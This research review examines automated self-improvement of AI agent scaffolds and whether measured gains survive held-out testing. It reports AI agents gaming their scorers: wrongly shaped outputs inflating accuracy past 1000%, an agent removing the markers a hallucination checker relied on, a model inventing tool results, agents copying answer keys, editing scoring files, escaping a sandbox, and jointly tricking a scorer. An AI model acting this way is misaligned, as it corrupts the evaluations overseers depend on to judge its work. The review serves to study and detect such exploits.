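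Robeyns and colleagues ran another search on AIME mathematics problems and GPQA science questions, but it produced little improvement. The agent averaged 76% across the two benchmarks, while o3-mini, to which it passed many of the questions, scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA without the scaffold. Because this was a new search on new benchmarks, it did not test the coding agent on unseen tasks. It does suggest that a scaffold adds little where the model is already strong, as with Claude on Polyglot.

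The Darwin Gödel Machine could have held out some tasks while using the same kind of search. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own scaffold for text-based games, with 20% of the tasks in three families of puzzles held out from the search. In two families, the best development score was 1.00, and the final scaffolds scored 0.98 and 1.00 on the held-out tasks. In the third, the score fell from 0.56 in development to 0.36 on the held-out tasks, where results varied widely across tasks. The starting scaffold had scored zero in that family, so the search had found a real improvement, but the development score overstated it by about half.

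## Have discovered designs exploited flaws in a scorer they could not edit?

STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine have both produced designs that could not edit the scorer but gained points from a flaw in it, without getting any better at the task.

### An accuracy of over 1000%

In STOP's parity problem, a program must label bitstrings with 0 or 1. The first version of the scorer divided the number of predictions that equalled the true labels by the number of test strings. It relied on the program returning its predictions as a flat list. The search then produced code that returned them in an array of another shape, and this code received an accuracy score of over 1000%, according to Zelikman and colleagues.

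They don't say which shape it was, but a column would explain the number. The scorer printed in their appendix uses 20 test strings per problem instance. NumPy, the Python library that makes the comparison, matches two flat lists of 20 numbers entry by entry, which takes 20 comparisons. If one of the lists is a column, NumPy compares every prediction with every label. That makes 400 comparisons, and no error message appears. About half of them agree, because zeros and ones are roughly equally common among the labels. The scorer still divides by 20:

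200 / 20 = 10, or 1000%

This does more than multiply the score by ten. Suppose that k of the 20 labels are 1 and that the program predicts 1 for m of the strings. The number of matches is then

km + (20 − k)(20 − m)

This formula uses only the two totals, so it no longer matters which string gets which label. If 12 labels are 1, a program that labels every string correctly scores 1040%, while one that always answers 1 scores 1200%. Averaged over many instances, a perfect program would score about 1050% and a coin flip about 1000%.

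A program that returns a flat list can't score more than 100%, so an improver that keeps the best-scoring candidate will always select one that returns a column instead. This can happen without anyone intending it, because ordinary matrix code often returns columns and one such program among many candidates is enough. GPT-4 had a description of the scorer in its prompt when it wrote programs for the parity problem, but Zelikman and colleagues don't claim that it was looking for the flaw.

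The error was hard to miss because it produced an accuracy above 100%, which is impossible. If a flaw had instead raised a mediocre program's score to 90%, that score would have looked like a good result.

The scorer printed in the appendix flattens both arrays before comparing them, which closes this loophole. The printed scorer for the noiseless parity problem, one of the five transfer tests, does not flatten them. But solutions to that problem averaged 81.7%, so at most one in twelve could have scored 1000%, and probably none did.

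When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce STOP's limits on calls to the model and the scorer, the improver also selected programs that exceeded them. Most of the first programs stayed within the limits, but those that exceeded them scored higher. The score measured the quality of the solution and did not account for the number of calls used.

### A perfect score for removing the markers

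The DGM case comes from a separate experiment on invented tool results. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes stopped calling its tools and instead wrote the call and an invented result as ordinary text. In one example, it reported that six Django tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to look for a scaffold that would prevent this.

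They ran the search for 150 iterations and scored each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, reasoning that an agent that invents results on one task will probably do so on others. The agent's code wrote markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. A model that imitates the log will copy the markers too, so the checker detected invented results by looking for markers in the model's own text. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log without invented results. If the log had none, the agent could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to Claude. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

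Agent 96 in the archive scored 1.67, the result of full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool result from the model's text if no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues regard this as an honest partial solution. Deleting the false text keeps an invented result from passing as a real one, though it doesn't stop the model from inventing it.

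Agent 114 reached 2.0 after two modifications. Despite instructions not to change the markers, it had replaced them with a differently structured record of the same tool calls. The model then had no markers to copy, so the checker found none. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the agent had not solved the underlying problem.

The edit looks like routine tidying, and a comment in the code describes it as a switch to a structured format. It's impossible to tell from the code whether Claude meant to defeat the checker or only to clean up the log. The search would have treated the change the same way in either case, because it scored agent 114 higher than agent 96.

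Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself. They report that such behaviour occurred more often when the functions were visible, but give no counts. Hiding the functions could not prevent the exploit because the agent knew about the markers from its instructions, and its own code wrote them. The agent therefore controlled part of the evidence that the fixed checker relied on.

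Every scorer has to read something that the agent produces. An agent can't remove its finished work, such as an answer or a patch, without failing the task, but it can change what it logs without changing what it does. If a separate program had recorded the tool calls, agent 114 would have gained nothing by changing its own log.

STOP had a similar overlap between the scorer and the editable code. In a test of how often models bypass restrictions, the improver's call to the scorer included a setting that kept the evaluated code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment. Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 10,000 new versions of the improver, and 0.42% contained code that appeared to run outside the sandbox. With an explicit warning, the rate was 0.46%, and the difference is well within chance. The researchers searched the programs for two strings that suggested a bypass but did not run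 them, so the test did not measure whether a bypass raised the score. It does show that a search can change how a fixed scorer runs if the editable code supplies the scorer's settings.

### Further cases in design search

Few other cases from design search are on record. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes one from a loop that rewrote the instructions of a judge, a language model that rated software quality from 1 to 5. The loop kept the instructions that gave the smallest average error against reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire rating guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the scoring program silently recorded every rating as a 3. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the placeholder.

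Wahi also reports agents that passed every test by reading answer keys left in their environment, although their true pass rate was 68%. Both cases come from one engineer's account of his own systems, and nobody else seems to have checked them. The case of the empty rating guide is still easy to believe, because it involves only ordinary software behaviour.

A case from a search over whole scaffolds is harder to classify. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich et al., 2026) evolved agents that write secure code. Its scorer counted a solution as functional if it passed the unit tests and as secure if a known attack on the program failed. In one version of the search, the model that proposed new scaffolds could read the scorer's raw error messages, and the search accepted any scaffold that did not lower the functional pass rate. In this version, the share of the 30 search tasks with solutions counted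 as both functional and secure rose from 46.7% with the starting scaffold to 100%. The researchers then read the records of the winning agent's runs and found that its code was not secure.

The agent could not have altered the scorer, because the system restored all scoring files before each evaluation. In a separate test without that protection, the agent edited the file that computes the score and got 100% on everything. Protecting the scorer therefore blocks the crudest exploit, but the protected scorer still tested security with known attacks. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, which judged scaffolds by results from the same tasks that the proposing model was working on. If they are right, the 100% score in the protected run was largely a fit to 30 particular attacks, and new tasks would have exposed it.

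Yu and colleagues also ran the DGM on this benchmark, where it repeatedly produced agents with assumptions about the search tasks written into their code. One agent treated every task as the same kind of memory error in the same text-decoding routine. This is overfitting to the search tasks, because that assumption is wrong for other bugs. It also qualifies the reassuring result that Zhang and colleagues got when they looked for memorised tests in their own agents. Yu and colleagues had a reason to look for faults in the DGM, because it competed with the method they were proposing, but their examples are specific.

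That makes about half a dozen cases, including the two from STOP and the DGM. Only those two are described in enough detail to reconstruct what happened. The small number may mean that exploitation is rare, or that few researchers look for it. Most reports of a design search describe the code of only one or two winners, and researchers have no reason to inspect more code when an exploit produces a believable score.

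Researchers have measured how often exploits occur in code optimisation, a neighbouring field in which a model rewrites a program to make it faster or better. A study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, reprinted in an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026), found that 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, improved the measured score without a gain on the real task. The figure was 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. These rates don't carry over to agent design, where one scaffold has to work on many tasks and can't exploit each one separately, but they suggest that a handful of published cases is a poor guide to how often exploits occur.

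There is also evidence that a search can make exploitation less common. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent for machine-learning research rewrite its own scaffold. The agent could see one score while it worked on a task, but the search chose between agents using a second score on private data. On a family of tasks not used in the search, the starting agent exploited the visible score in 55% of cases and a later agent in 32%. An agent built by engineers at Weco AI, the company that developed the system, did so in 39%. The researchers say they never explicitly optimised for less exploitation, but the private score did penalise agents whose solutions looked good only on the visible one. The company reported these figures itself, and they cover a single line of agents.

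### Would new tasks have exposed these designs?

Suppose an exploit adds b points to a design's score on any set of tasks, and that the design's real improvement is r on the search set and r′ on the held-out set. The optimism gap is then

(r + b) − (r′ + b) = r − r′

The exploit adds b to the score on both sets, so it cancels out of the gap between them. If the design has no real improvement, both sets still show a gain of b and the result looks like perfect transfer. A design without the exploit will usually have a positive gap because some of its score was luck, so a team that trusts designs with small gaps would prefer the one with the exploit.

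This assumes that the exploit raises the score by the same amount on every task, which is true in only some of the reported cases.

| Case | Why the score rose | Would new tasks with the same scorer expose it? | What else would expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP, parity | The scorer compared every prediction with every label | No, the score would be about 1000% again | Rejecting any accuracy above 100% |
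| DGM, invented tool results | The agent no longer wrote the markers | No, the checker would again find no markers | A log kept outside the agent; reading the edit |
| Wahi, empty rating guide | The scoring program filled in a 3 everywhere | No, if the new reference ratings have a similar average | Checking whether ratings differ between good and bad software; reading the instructions |
| Wahi, answer keys | The agents copied the answers | Yes, if the answers to the new tasks are not in the environment | Removing the stored answers |
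| Yu and colleagues, DGM agents | The code assumed the kinds of bug found in the search tasks | Yes, on tasks with other bugs | Reading the code |

Exploits keep working on new tasks if they rely on something common to all tasks, such as the formula for accuracy or the way the checker finds inventions, and fail if they rely on facts about individual tasks. A held-out set therefore helps detect leaked answers and hard-coded assumptions, but it can't test the scoring program itself.

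A second scorer helps only if it lacks the same flaw. Testing an agent on another benchmark usually changes both the tasks and the scorer, so it is a stronger test than changing the tasks alone. But agent 114's edit would work on both benchmarks if both scorers read the agent's own log.

Inspecting the code does not depend on the score. Agent 114's edit is short, and a person who knows what the markers are for can see the problem at once. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) automates this step. In its system, a second agent reads each new program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Programs that it flags can't become parents, so a flagged exploit can't spread to later generations.

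However, the inspector has to recognise the exploit. The wrongly shaped array in STOP would be easy to overlook in a long program, because returning a column is not suspicious in itself. A language model acting as inspector can also be too easy to convince. Yu and colleagues use one to judge whether a change to a scaffold is overfitted, but they don't show it the failures that led to the change. They argue that a judge that has seen a real failure can justify any edit that addresses it, and ends up accepting everything.

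### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

The DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent both used SWE-bench Verified in their searches. Zhang and colleagues chose it to avoid wasting money on unsolvable tasks, and they describe all of its tasks as solvable. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 to provide solvable tasks. It had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

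OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

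In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require implementation details that a correct solution need not have. For example, the tests for one problem from the code checker Pylint require a function name that the description does not mention, so solutions that use a different name fail. In another 18.8%, the tests check for functionality that the description does not specify. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1% of the problems have other faults.

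The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3, a strong model, often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500, and the 362 unaudited problems may contain more. The audit was also likely to miss tests that accept wrong solutions, because such tests make a problem easier and would tend to occur among the problems that o3 solved reliably. A search could exploit these lenient tests more easily than other faulty tests.

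OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the problems in training. It used GPT-5 to question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Earlier exposure to a problem can help a model pass a faulty test. For one Django problem, the tests require a parameter that the description does not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced it.

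OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI has since done a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, after the best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Did discovered scaffolds profit from these faults?

There is no direct evidence that they did. The DGM's final agent solved about 60 more of its 200 search tasks than the starting agent. If the 82 faulty problems were spread evenly over the benchmark, about 33 of them would be among those 200. Even if the starting agent had failed all 33 and the final agent had solved them all, they would explain only about half of the gain. The real share is probably much smaller, because most of the faulty problems have tests that reject good solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the task never states. A general improvement in the scaffold does not help an agent guess that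 name.

The DGM had a way to learn such details, because o1 could read the private tests when it proposed changes. For example, o1 might have found that the tests often expect the solution the Django developers chose, and suggested that the agent follow the existing code's conventions more closely. Such advice would also be sensible in ordinary work, so it is hard to say whether a resulting gain is exploitation.

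Training on the problems can't explain the gain by itself, because the starting and final agents used the same model. But a scaffold can still affect how much of what the model memorized ends up in the answer. The final agent makes several attempts and selects among them, so it has more chances to produce a repair that the model has partly memorized. OpenAI did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the DGM's search. Zhang and colleagues thought that SWE-bench was probably in the training data of current models, and that Polyglot was less likely to be.

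The SWE-bench agent also improved on Polyglot, which uses different tests, so it is implausible that flaws in SWE-bench's tests account for its whole improvement, though they could account for part of it.

Apart from the faults in individual tests, SWE-bench's scoring program has another weakness. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) points out that the program relies on test results from the same environment in which the agent's patch runs, so a patch can influence the evidence about itself. Agent 114 could similarly influence the evidence about itself through its markers. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, and the published changes to the best agents don't suggest that they exploited the weakness in SWE-bench's scorer. More capable agents may look for such weaknesses. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’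 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents under test at OpenAI had made coordinated efforts to trick their scorer into accepting cheats. This suggests that agents may be able to manipulate a scorer even when it is outside the code.

As a first check on the DGM, Zhang and colleagues could remove the faulty problems from the 200 and compare the starting and final agents again, using their existing results. If the gain stayed near 30 points, those faults would have contributed little. Measuring the effect of training on the problems would require new runs on issues that developers reported after the model's training had ended.

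## What do studies that hide their tests from the search find?

Five studies from 2026 kept tests hidden from the search, so they show how much of a measured gain carries over to tasks that did not influence the design. The gain on the hidden tests ranged from none to more than the gain measured during the search. The hidden tests also varied widely: other tasks from the same benchmark, new levels of the same game, unseen data from the same competition, or benchmarks from other fields.

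### Other tasks from the same benchmark

Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands, such as setting up a web server or recovering a lost password. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, started from one agent built on GPT-5.5 and let three programs improve its scaffold. Each program could make 200 trial runs on 12 hard tasks. The researchers then ran the resulting agents on 10 other hard tasks, which have a 30-minute time limit instead of 15 minutes. In a second phase, each program got another 200 trial runs, this time on all 22 tasks. Every score comes from two attempts per task.

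GEPA, one of the programs, rewrote only the prompt in this comparison. Meta Harness uses a coding agent to edit the scaffold's code. RELAI-VCL, which comes from the three researchers' employer, can change the prompt, the tools and the code. It rejects any change that makes the agent fail a task it could already solve.

The paper reports transfer as a score on all 22 tasks, including the 12 that the search had used. Subtracting the results on those 12 gives the score on the 10 new tasks. For example, the starting agent succeeded in 25 of 44 attempts on all 22 tasks and in 15 of 24 on the 12 used in the search, so it succeeded in 10 of 20 on the new ones.

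| Agent | 12 search tasks | 10 new tasks | All 22 tasks | All 22 after the second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% | – |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA's agent gained 8 points on the search tasks and lost 15 on the new ones, an optimism gap of 23 points. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103 by adding lessons about individual search tasks. Those lessons are better evidence of overfitting than the scores, because with 20 attempts per agent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 15 points. Across all 22 tasks, GEPA's agent had only one fewer successful attempt than the starting agent.

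Meta Harness gained the least on the search tasks and the most on the new ones. It made the scaffold better at detecting when a command had finished and at handling malformed tool calls, which can help with any task. The paper ranks RELAI-VCL first for transfer only because it uses the score on all 22 tasks, which include the search tasks. On the new tasks alone, RELAI-VCL's agent had one fewer successful attempt than Meta Harness's, which is not a meaningful difference.

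Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi mainly wanted to know whether gains compound, meaning that a second round of optimisation adds to the first. They conclude that only RELAI-VCL's gains compound. But its agent went from 32 to 34 successful attempts out of 44, which is far too small a change to support that conclusion. GEPA's agent went from 24 to 32, but by then all 22 tasks were part of its search, and there was no third group of tasks to test it on. Meta Harness's agent dropped from 30 to 26. RELAI-VCL has the highest average over the three stages, 76.4%, but unseen tasks make up only 15% of the weight in that average.

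The researchers suspect that RELAI-VCL's rule filters out shortcuts, because a change that fixes one task without breaking the others is less likely to be specific to that task. This is plausible, but the three programs also differ in which parts of the scaffold they can edit. Running RELAI-VCL with and without the rule would be a fairer test.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, used more of the benchmark and found no transfer. They divided the 89 tasks of a corrected version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the final scaffold and 34 for the test. Their search method was Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), which revises prompts, tools and memory using reports on the agent's runs and their test results. The search started from a minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool.

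On the 34 held-out tasks, the average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. Each model ran the tasks twice, so the gain and the loss each amount to about one attempt in 68.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that automated searches seem prone to severe overfitting, but the gain that failed to carry over was small. When they let AHE search on all 89 tasks and scored it on the same tasks, the average rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The unchanged starting scaffold's score could vary by more than that. With GPT-5.4 mini, it scored 59.4% in one set of runs and 56.9% in another. With double the search budget, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 5.1 points on the search tasks but lost 0.3 points on the held-out tasks. That looks more like overfitting, although part of the gain arose because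 the starting scaffold scored lower in those runs.

The edits the researchers describe don't look like memorisation either. AHE added instructions for the agent to produce its output early, copy fragile files before changing them and recheck the requirements before finishing. The researchers' examples of task-specific facts, such as how to count tokens in one dataset, come from a separate experiment in which the program revised the scaffold for each task individually.

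A more likely explanation, which the researchers also offer, is that the scaffold may matter little on Terminal-Bench, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that a model can solve. A search would then have little to gain on any task, whether or not it is in the search set.

For a user with a fixed budget, extra attempts at each task worked better than AHE. When neither method had access to the tests, five independent attempts per task, with the model choosing the best one, scored 72.3% on average, compared with 67.4% for AHE. When both had access, the scores were 82.0% and 69.7%, but the extra attempts then require a reliable test for every new task, which a good scaffold would not need.

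### New levels and other games

Terminal-Bench has a fixed list of tasks, but a game can supply new ones, so researchers can control how much the test tasks differ from those used in the search. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six games, four of which have levels at five degrees of difficulty. Its program generates the test levels first and rejects duplicates when it generates the search levels. The search receives records and scores from its own levels, but it can't open the benchmark's code or run levels by itself.

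They tested AHE and two other methods. ACE maintains a playbook of written advice. HyperAgents edits the agent's code, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and may also rewrite the program that makes the edits. Three methods and six games give 18 combinations at most levels of the comparison:

| Level | Test | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Search levels, played again later | 10 of 18 |
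| G1 | New levels of the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder levels of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | Another game that needs the same main ability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that needs a different main ability (HyperAgents only) | 5 of 8 |

If the edits had no effect, about half of the combinations would still improve by chance. The results for new levels and harder levels are clearly better than that, but those for other games are not. The gains also vary widely in size. HyperAgents more than doubled its score on new levels of the game Combat, from 0.597 to 1.433, while ACE went from 0 to 0.020 on the game MC.

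Agents improved less often on levels they had already played (G0) than on new ones (G1 to G4), but the G0 replays take place during the search, so they test an unfinished agent, whereas G1 to G4 test the final one. G0 shows whether an agent keeps what it has learned, but it can't serve as the search-set score in an optimism gap.

Xu and colleagues express each gain as a share of the room for improvement:

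HCI = (s_a − s_b) / (s_r − s_b)

Here s_b is the score before the search, s_a is the score after it and s_r is a reference score. On new levels of Combat and Farm, the printed values imply that the reference is the best score any of the three methods reached, so the best method automatically gets an HCI ("headroom-closed index") of 100%, whether or not its score is perfect. The index also magnifies small changes when the starting score is close to the reference. For example, AHE's score on new levels of Farm fell from 1.105 to 1.080, which gives an HCI of −33.8%.

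Transfer between games depended on the direction. All three methods improved on Sweepmine after searching on Hero, but all three did slightly worse on Hero after searching on Sweepmine. The DGM's transfer between SWE-bench and Polyglot also depended on the direction. In one case, searching on another game worked as well as searching on the target game, with HyperAgents scoring 1.191 on Farm after a search on Combat and 1.179 after a search on Farm.

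Xu and colleagues also tested directly whether the variety of the search set matters, by running HyperAgents once with varied levels and once with a single fixed level. On new Combat levels, the varied search raised the score by 0.836 and the single-level search raised it by 0.175. On hard Combat levels, the gains were 1.081 and 0.274. On Hero, the varied search did better on hard levels (0.082 against 0.017) but slightly worse on medium ones (0.085 against 0.100), and all the scores are so low that the differences may be noise.

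A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the 915 pieces of advice and other changes that the methods had kept at the end. Only 14% of ACE's changes, 8% of AHE's and 37% of HyperAgents' could apply to more than one game. Improvements carried over to new levels much more reliably than to other games, which is unsurprising because a note about the rules of Combat helps on every new level of Combat but is useless in Sweepmine.

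### Benchmarks outside the search

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI tested their agents on tasks further removed from the search than those in the other studies. In an eight-day run, their self-rewriting research agent practised on three kinds of task: training models, finding good heuristics for combinatorial problems, and improving the scaffolds of other agents.

The search grades each agent by its average score on private data, and keeps a new version only if its grade beats the best so far. The working agent has no access to the private scores, but the program that writes the next version can read the grades. The private data are therefore still part of the search set.

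The search accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent the company's engineers developed over two years scored 0.749. In two more runs, the search accepted two and four rewrites.

The researchers used four benchmarks that had played no part in the search to compare the starting agent (AIDE_0), the best agents after 47 and 85 steps (AIDE_47 and AIDE_85) and the human-designed agent.

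| Benchmark | Type of work | Tasks × runs | Best of the searched agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Algorithm problems from programming contests | 10 × 10 | AIDE_85 |
| MLE-Bench | Kaggle competitions in machine learning | 22 × 3 | AIDE_47 |
| FML-Bench | Research code for machine learning | 18 × 3 | AIDE_85 |
| WeatherBench 2 | Improving a physics-based weather model | 1 × 3 | AIDE_47 |

AIDE_47 and AIDE_85 both beat AIDE_0 on all four external benchmarks, and AIDE_85 matched or beat the human-designed agent on all four, so the gain extends beyond the practice tasks. The progress from AIDE_47 to AIDE_85 is less certain. Two more promotions had raised the grade, but AIDE_85 beat AIDE_47 on only two of the four benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues say that uneven results are to be expected when the grade averages over such different tasks, but the same pattern could also appear if the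 last promotions were partly due to luck.

Weather forecasting was the most distant test, since the search included nothing like it. AIDE_47 and AIDE_85 found the same family of improvements to the model's numerical methods in all three runs. AIDE_0 and the human-designed agent found a comparable solution in at most one run each. The result is striking, but it comes from a single task.

The changes to the scaffold help explain why the gains carried over so widely. AIDE_0 puts the full history of its earlier attempts into every prompt, so its prompts keep growing. AIDE_85 uses a short summary instead, which makes its prompts about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. On a fixed budget, shorter prompts leave more money for further attempts. AIDE_85 also switches between several strategies instead of always refining its best solution. Both changes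 are useful in a long search on any subject.

Part of the rise in the grade may instead come from a patch that AIDE_85 added. The private scoring script for one practice task crashed on all test cases whenever a single case failed, and the patch prevents this. The researchers regard the patch as a repair, not an exploit, but it could raise the grade without making the agent better at research, and that gain would not show up on any of the external benchmarks. Weco AI also ran the external comparison itself, on a single line of agents.

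### Noise or memorised data?

When a gain disappears on hidden tests, the search may have chosen designs that scored well by luck, or the designs may contain something specific to the search data. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which of these two explanations accounts for a known problem with long searches. Their system searches for machine-learning solutions to Kaggle competitions, not for agent designs, and the agents that write the solutions stay the same. The study is still relevant because the system also tests many candidates and builds on those with high scores.

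In earlier systems of this kind, test performance peaked early and then declined, and researchers blamed overfitting. Each agent chose its own split of the available data into training and validation parts and reported its own score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues first ran their system this way and then with what they call hidden consistent evaluation. This method uses 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% to score candidates during the search and 10% to choose the final solution. The split is the same for every candidate, a separate program computes the scores, and the agents never see the labels in the two smaller parts.

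The table shows how high the final solutions would have ranked among the human entrants, averaged over 30 competitions, where 100 is first place.

| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden consistent evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With self-reported scores, the system made no progress after the first day. The table shows a half-point drop, but that is much smaller than the standard error of about 4 points. With hidden consistent evaluation, the system kept improving. Its advantage was 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72 according to the table, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4.

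Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, caused the earlier decline. If every agent chooses its own split, a mediocre solution can get a high score on an easy split and survive. A fixed split removes that advantage because every solution is scored on the same data. The researchers also compared choosing the final solution by its score on the 10% of the data used in the search with choosing it by its score on an unseen 10%. If the search had overfitted, the first method should have given much worse results. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising with both methods.

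The table also shows that hidden consistent evaluation already had a 16.5-point advantage after three hours, which supports their view. Overfitting through reuse should build up as the search goes on, so a large difference this early suggests that the self-reported scores were misleading from the start.

But the new procedure fixed the split, hid the labels and took the scoring away from the agents all at once. Hiding the labels makes memorisation much harder, so its absence under the new procedure doesn't show that it was absent under the old one. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents that had the validation examples and instructions to maximise the score did train on those examples. The paper also mentions programming errors that gave perfect validation scores whatever the data. Such errors are a separate cause from bad luck and memorisation, and external scoring would remove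 them even if the splits still varied. Testing a fixed split with visible labels, and changing splits with hidden labels, would separate these causes.

The remaining loss was small. Choosing the final solution by its test score, which is impossible in practice, would have improved the rank by about 4 points, and some of that gain would come from picking a solution that scored well by luck. The researchers add that real overfitting may still become a problem with more computing power.

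Both causes occur in searches for agent designs. GEPA's prompt with its lessons about individual tasks is a clear case of memorisation, and so are the DGM agents in which Yu and colleagues found assumptions about particular bugs. AHE's 2-point gain on Terminal-Bench could easily be luck. The distinction matters because more test runs reduce only the effect of luck, and hiding the content of tasks prevents only memorisation.

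### Why do the results differ?

The five studies measured different things, so the numbers in this table are not comparable from row to row.

| Study | What the search changed | Search set | Result on the search set | Hidden test | Result on the hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi | Prompt or whole scaffold | 12 terminal tasks | GEPA +8, Meta Harness +4, RELAI-VCL +17 points | 10 other terminal tasks | −15, +20 and +15 points |
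| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Scaffold | 45 terminal tasks, 10 more for the final choice | +2 points in a separate search on all 89 tasks | 34 other terminal tasks | No change |
| Xu and colleagues | Prompts, memory and code | Levels of one game | Better on replays in 10 of 18 cases | New levels; harder levels; another game | Better in 16, 14 and 9 of 18 cases |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Scaffold of a research agent | Private data from three kinds of research task | Grade up from 0.703 to 0.778 | Four other benchmarks | Better on all four |
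| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | Machine-learning solutions | 10% of the labelled data in each competition | Nearly as good a basis for the final choice as unseen data | The competitions' test data | Rank up from 71.8 to 76.0 between 24 and 72 hours |

The results of the two Terminal-Bench studies may be consistent. The three optimisers that Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi tested gained 7 points on average on the new tasks, with a standard error of about 13. AHE's average change was zero, with a standard error of about 5 points if all attempts are independent. Both results are compatible with a true gain of a few points or with no gain.

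AHE is the most useful comparison because two teams tested it. It gained nothing on new terminal tasks, but on new levels of Combat it raised the score from 0.674 to 1.427. The kind of task is a good explanation for the difference, though the teams also used different set-ups, which may have contributed. All levels of Combat follow the same rules, so a lesson from one level applies to the next. Terminal-Bench tasks have little in common beyond the command line, so a lesson about tokenising a dataset doesn't help with a web server.

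The distance between the search tasks and the test tasks is therefore hard to judge by subject. Weather forecasting has little to do with programming contests, but an agent that works within a budget benefits from shorter prompts in both. Transfer depends on whether the weakness that the search corrected also limits performance on the test. GEPA added advice on particular tasks and did worse on new ones, while Meta Harness fixed its handling of commands, which every terminal task requires.

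The scaffold also has to affect scores on the tasks being used. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of search, sets two conditions for a fair test. Scores must respond to improvements in the scaffold instead of depending mainly on the model, and scores on the validation tasks and the final test tasks must respond to those improvements in similar ways. Terminal-Bench may fail the first condition. A commenter on Hugging Face, apparently from the team behind the AHE experiment, writes that the team's results don't show scaffold search to be ineffective and calls for benchmarks that are sensitive to the scaffold.

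Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that the scaffold matters on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. Letting the agent revise its scaffold while playing raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misjudged the size of the symbols and was still on the second level after 1,415 actions. When it could write its own tools, it made one that compares symbols pixel by pixel and finished the game in 256 actions. The agent adapted its scaffold to the same game that determined its score, so these results don't show that the improvements transfer.

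The kind of feedback also differed. In AIRA2, the agents saw only a score from the hidden data, while GEPA and AHE could read what happened in each run. But the methods in SelfImprove-Bench also received detailed records, and their gains usually carried over to new levels. The results may differ because of how often the same tasks were repeated. GEPA's 200 trial runs on 12 tasks averaged about 17 per task, so a note about one task kept helping during the search. In SelfImprove-Bench, the search normally moved on to a new level after each round of edits, so a note about a single level soon stopped helping.

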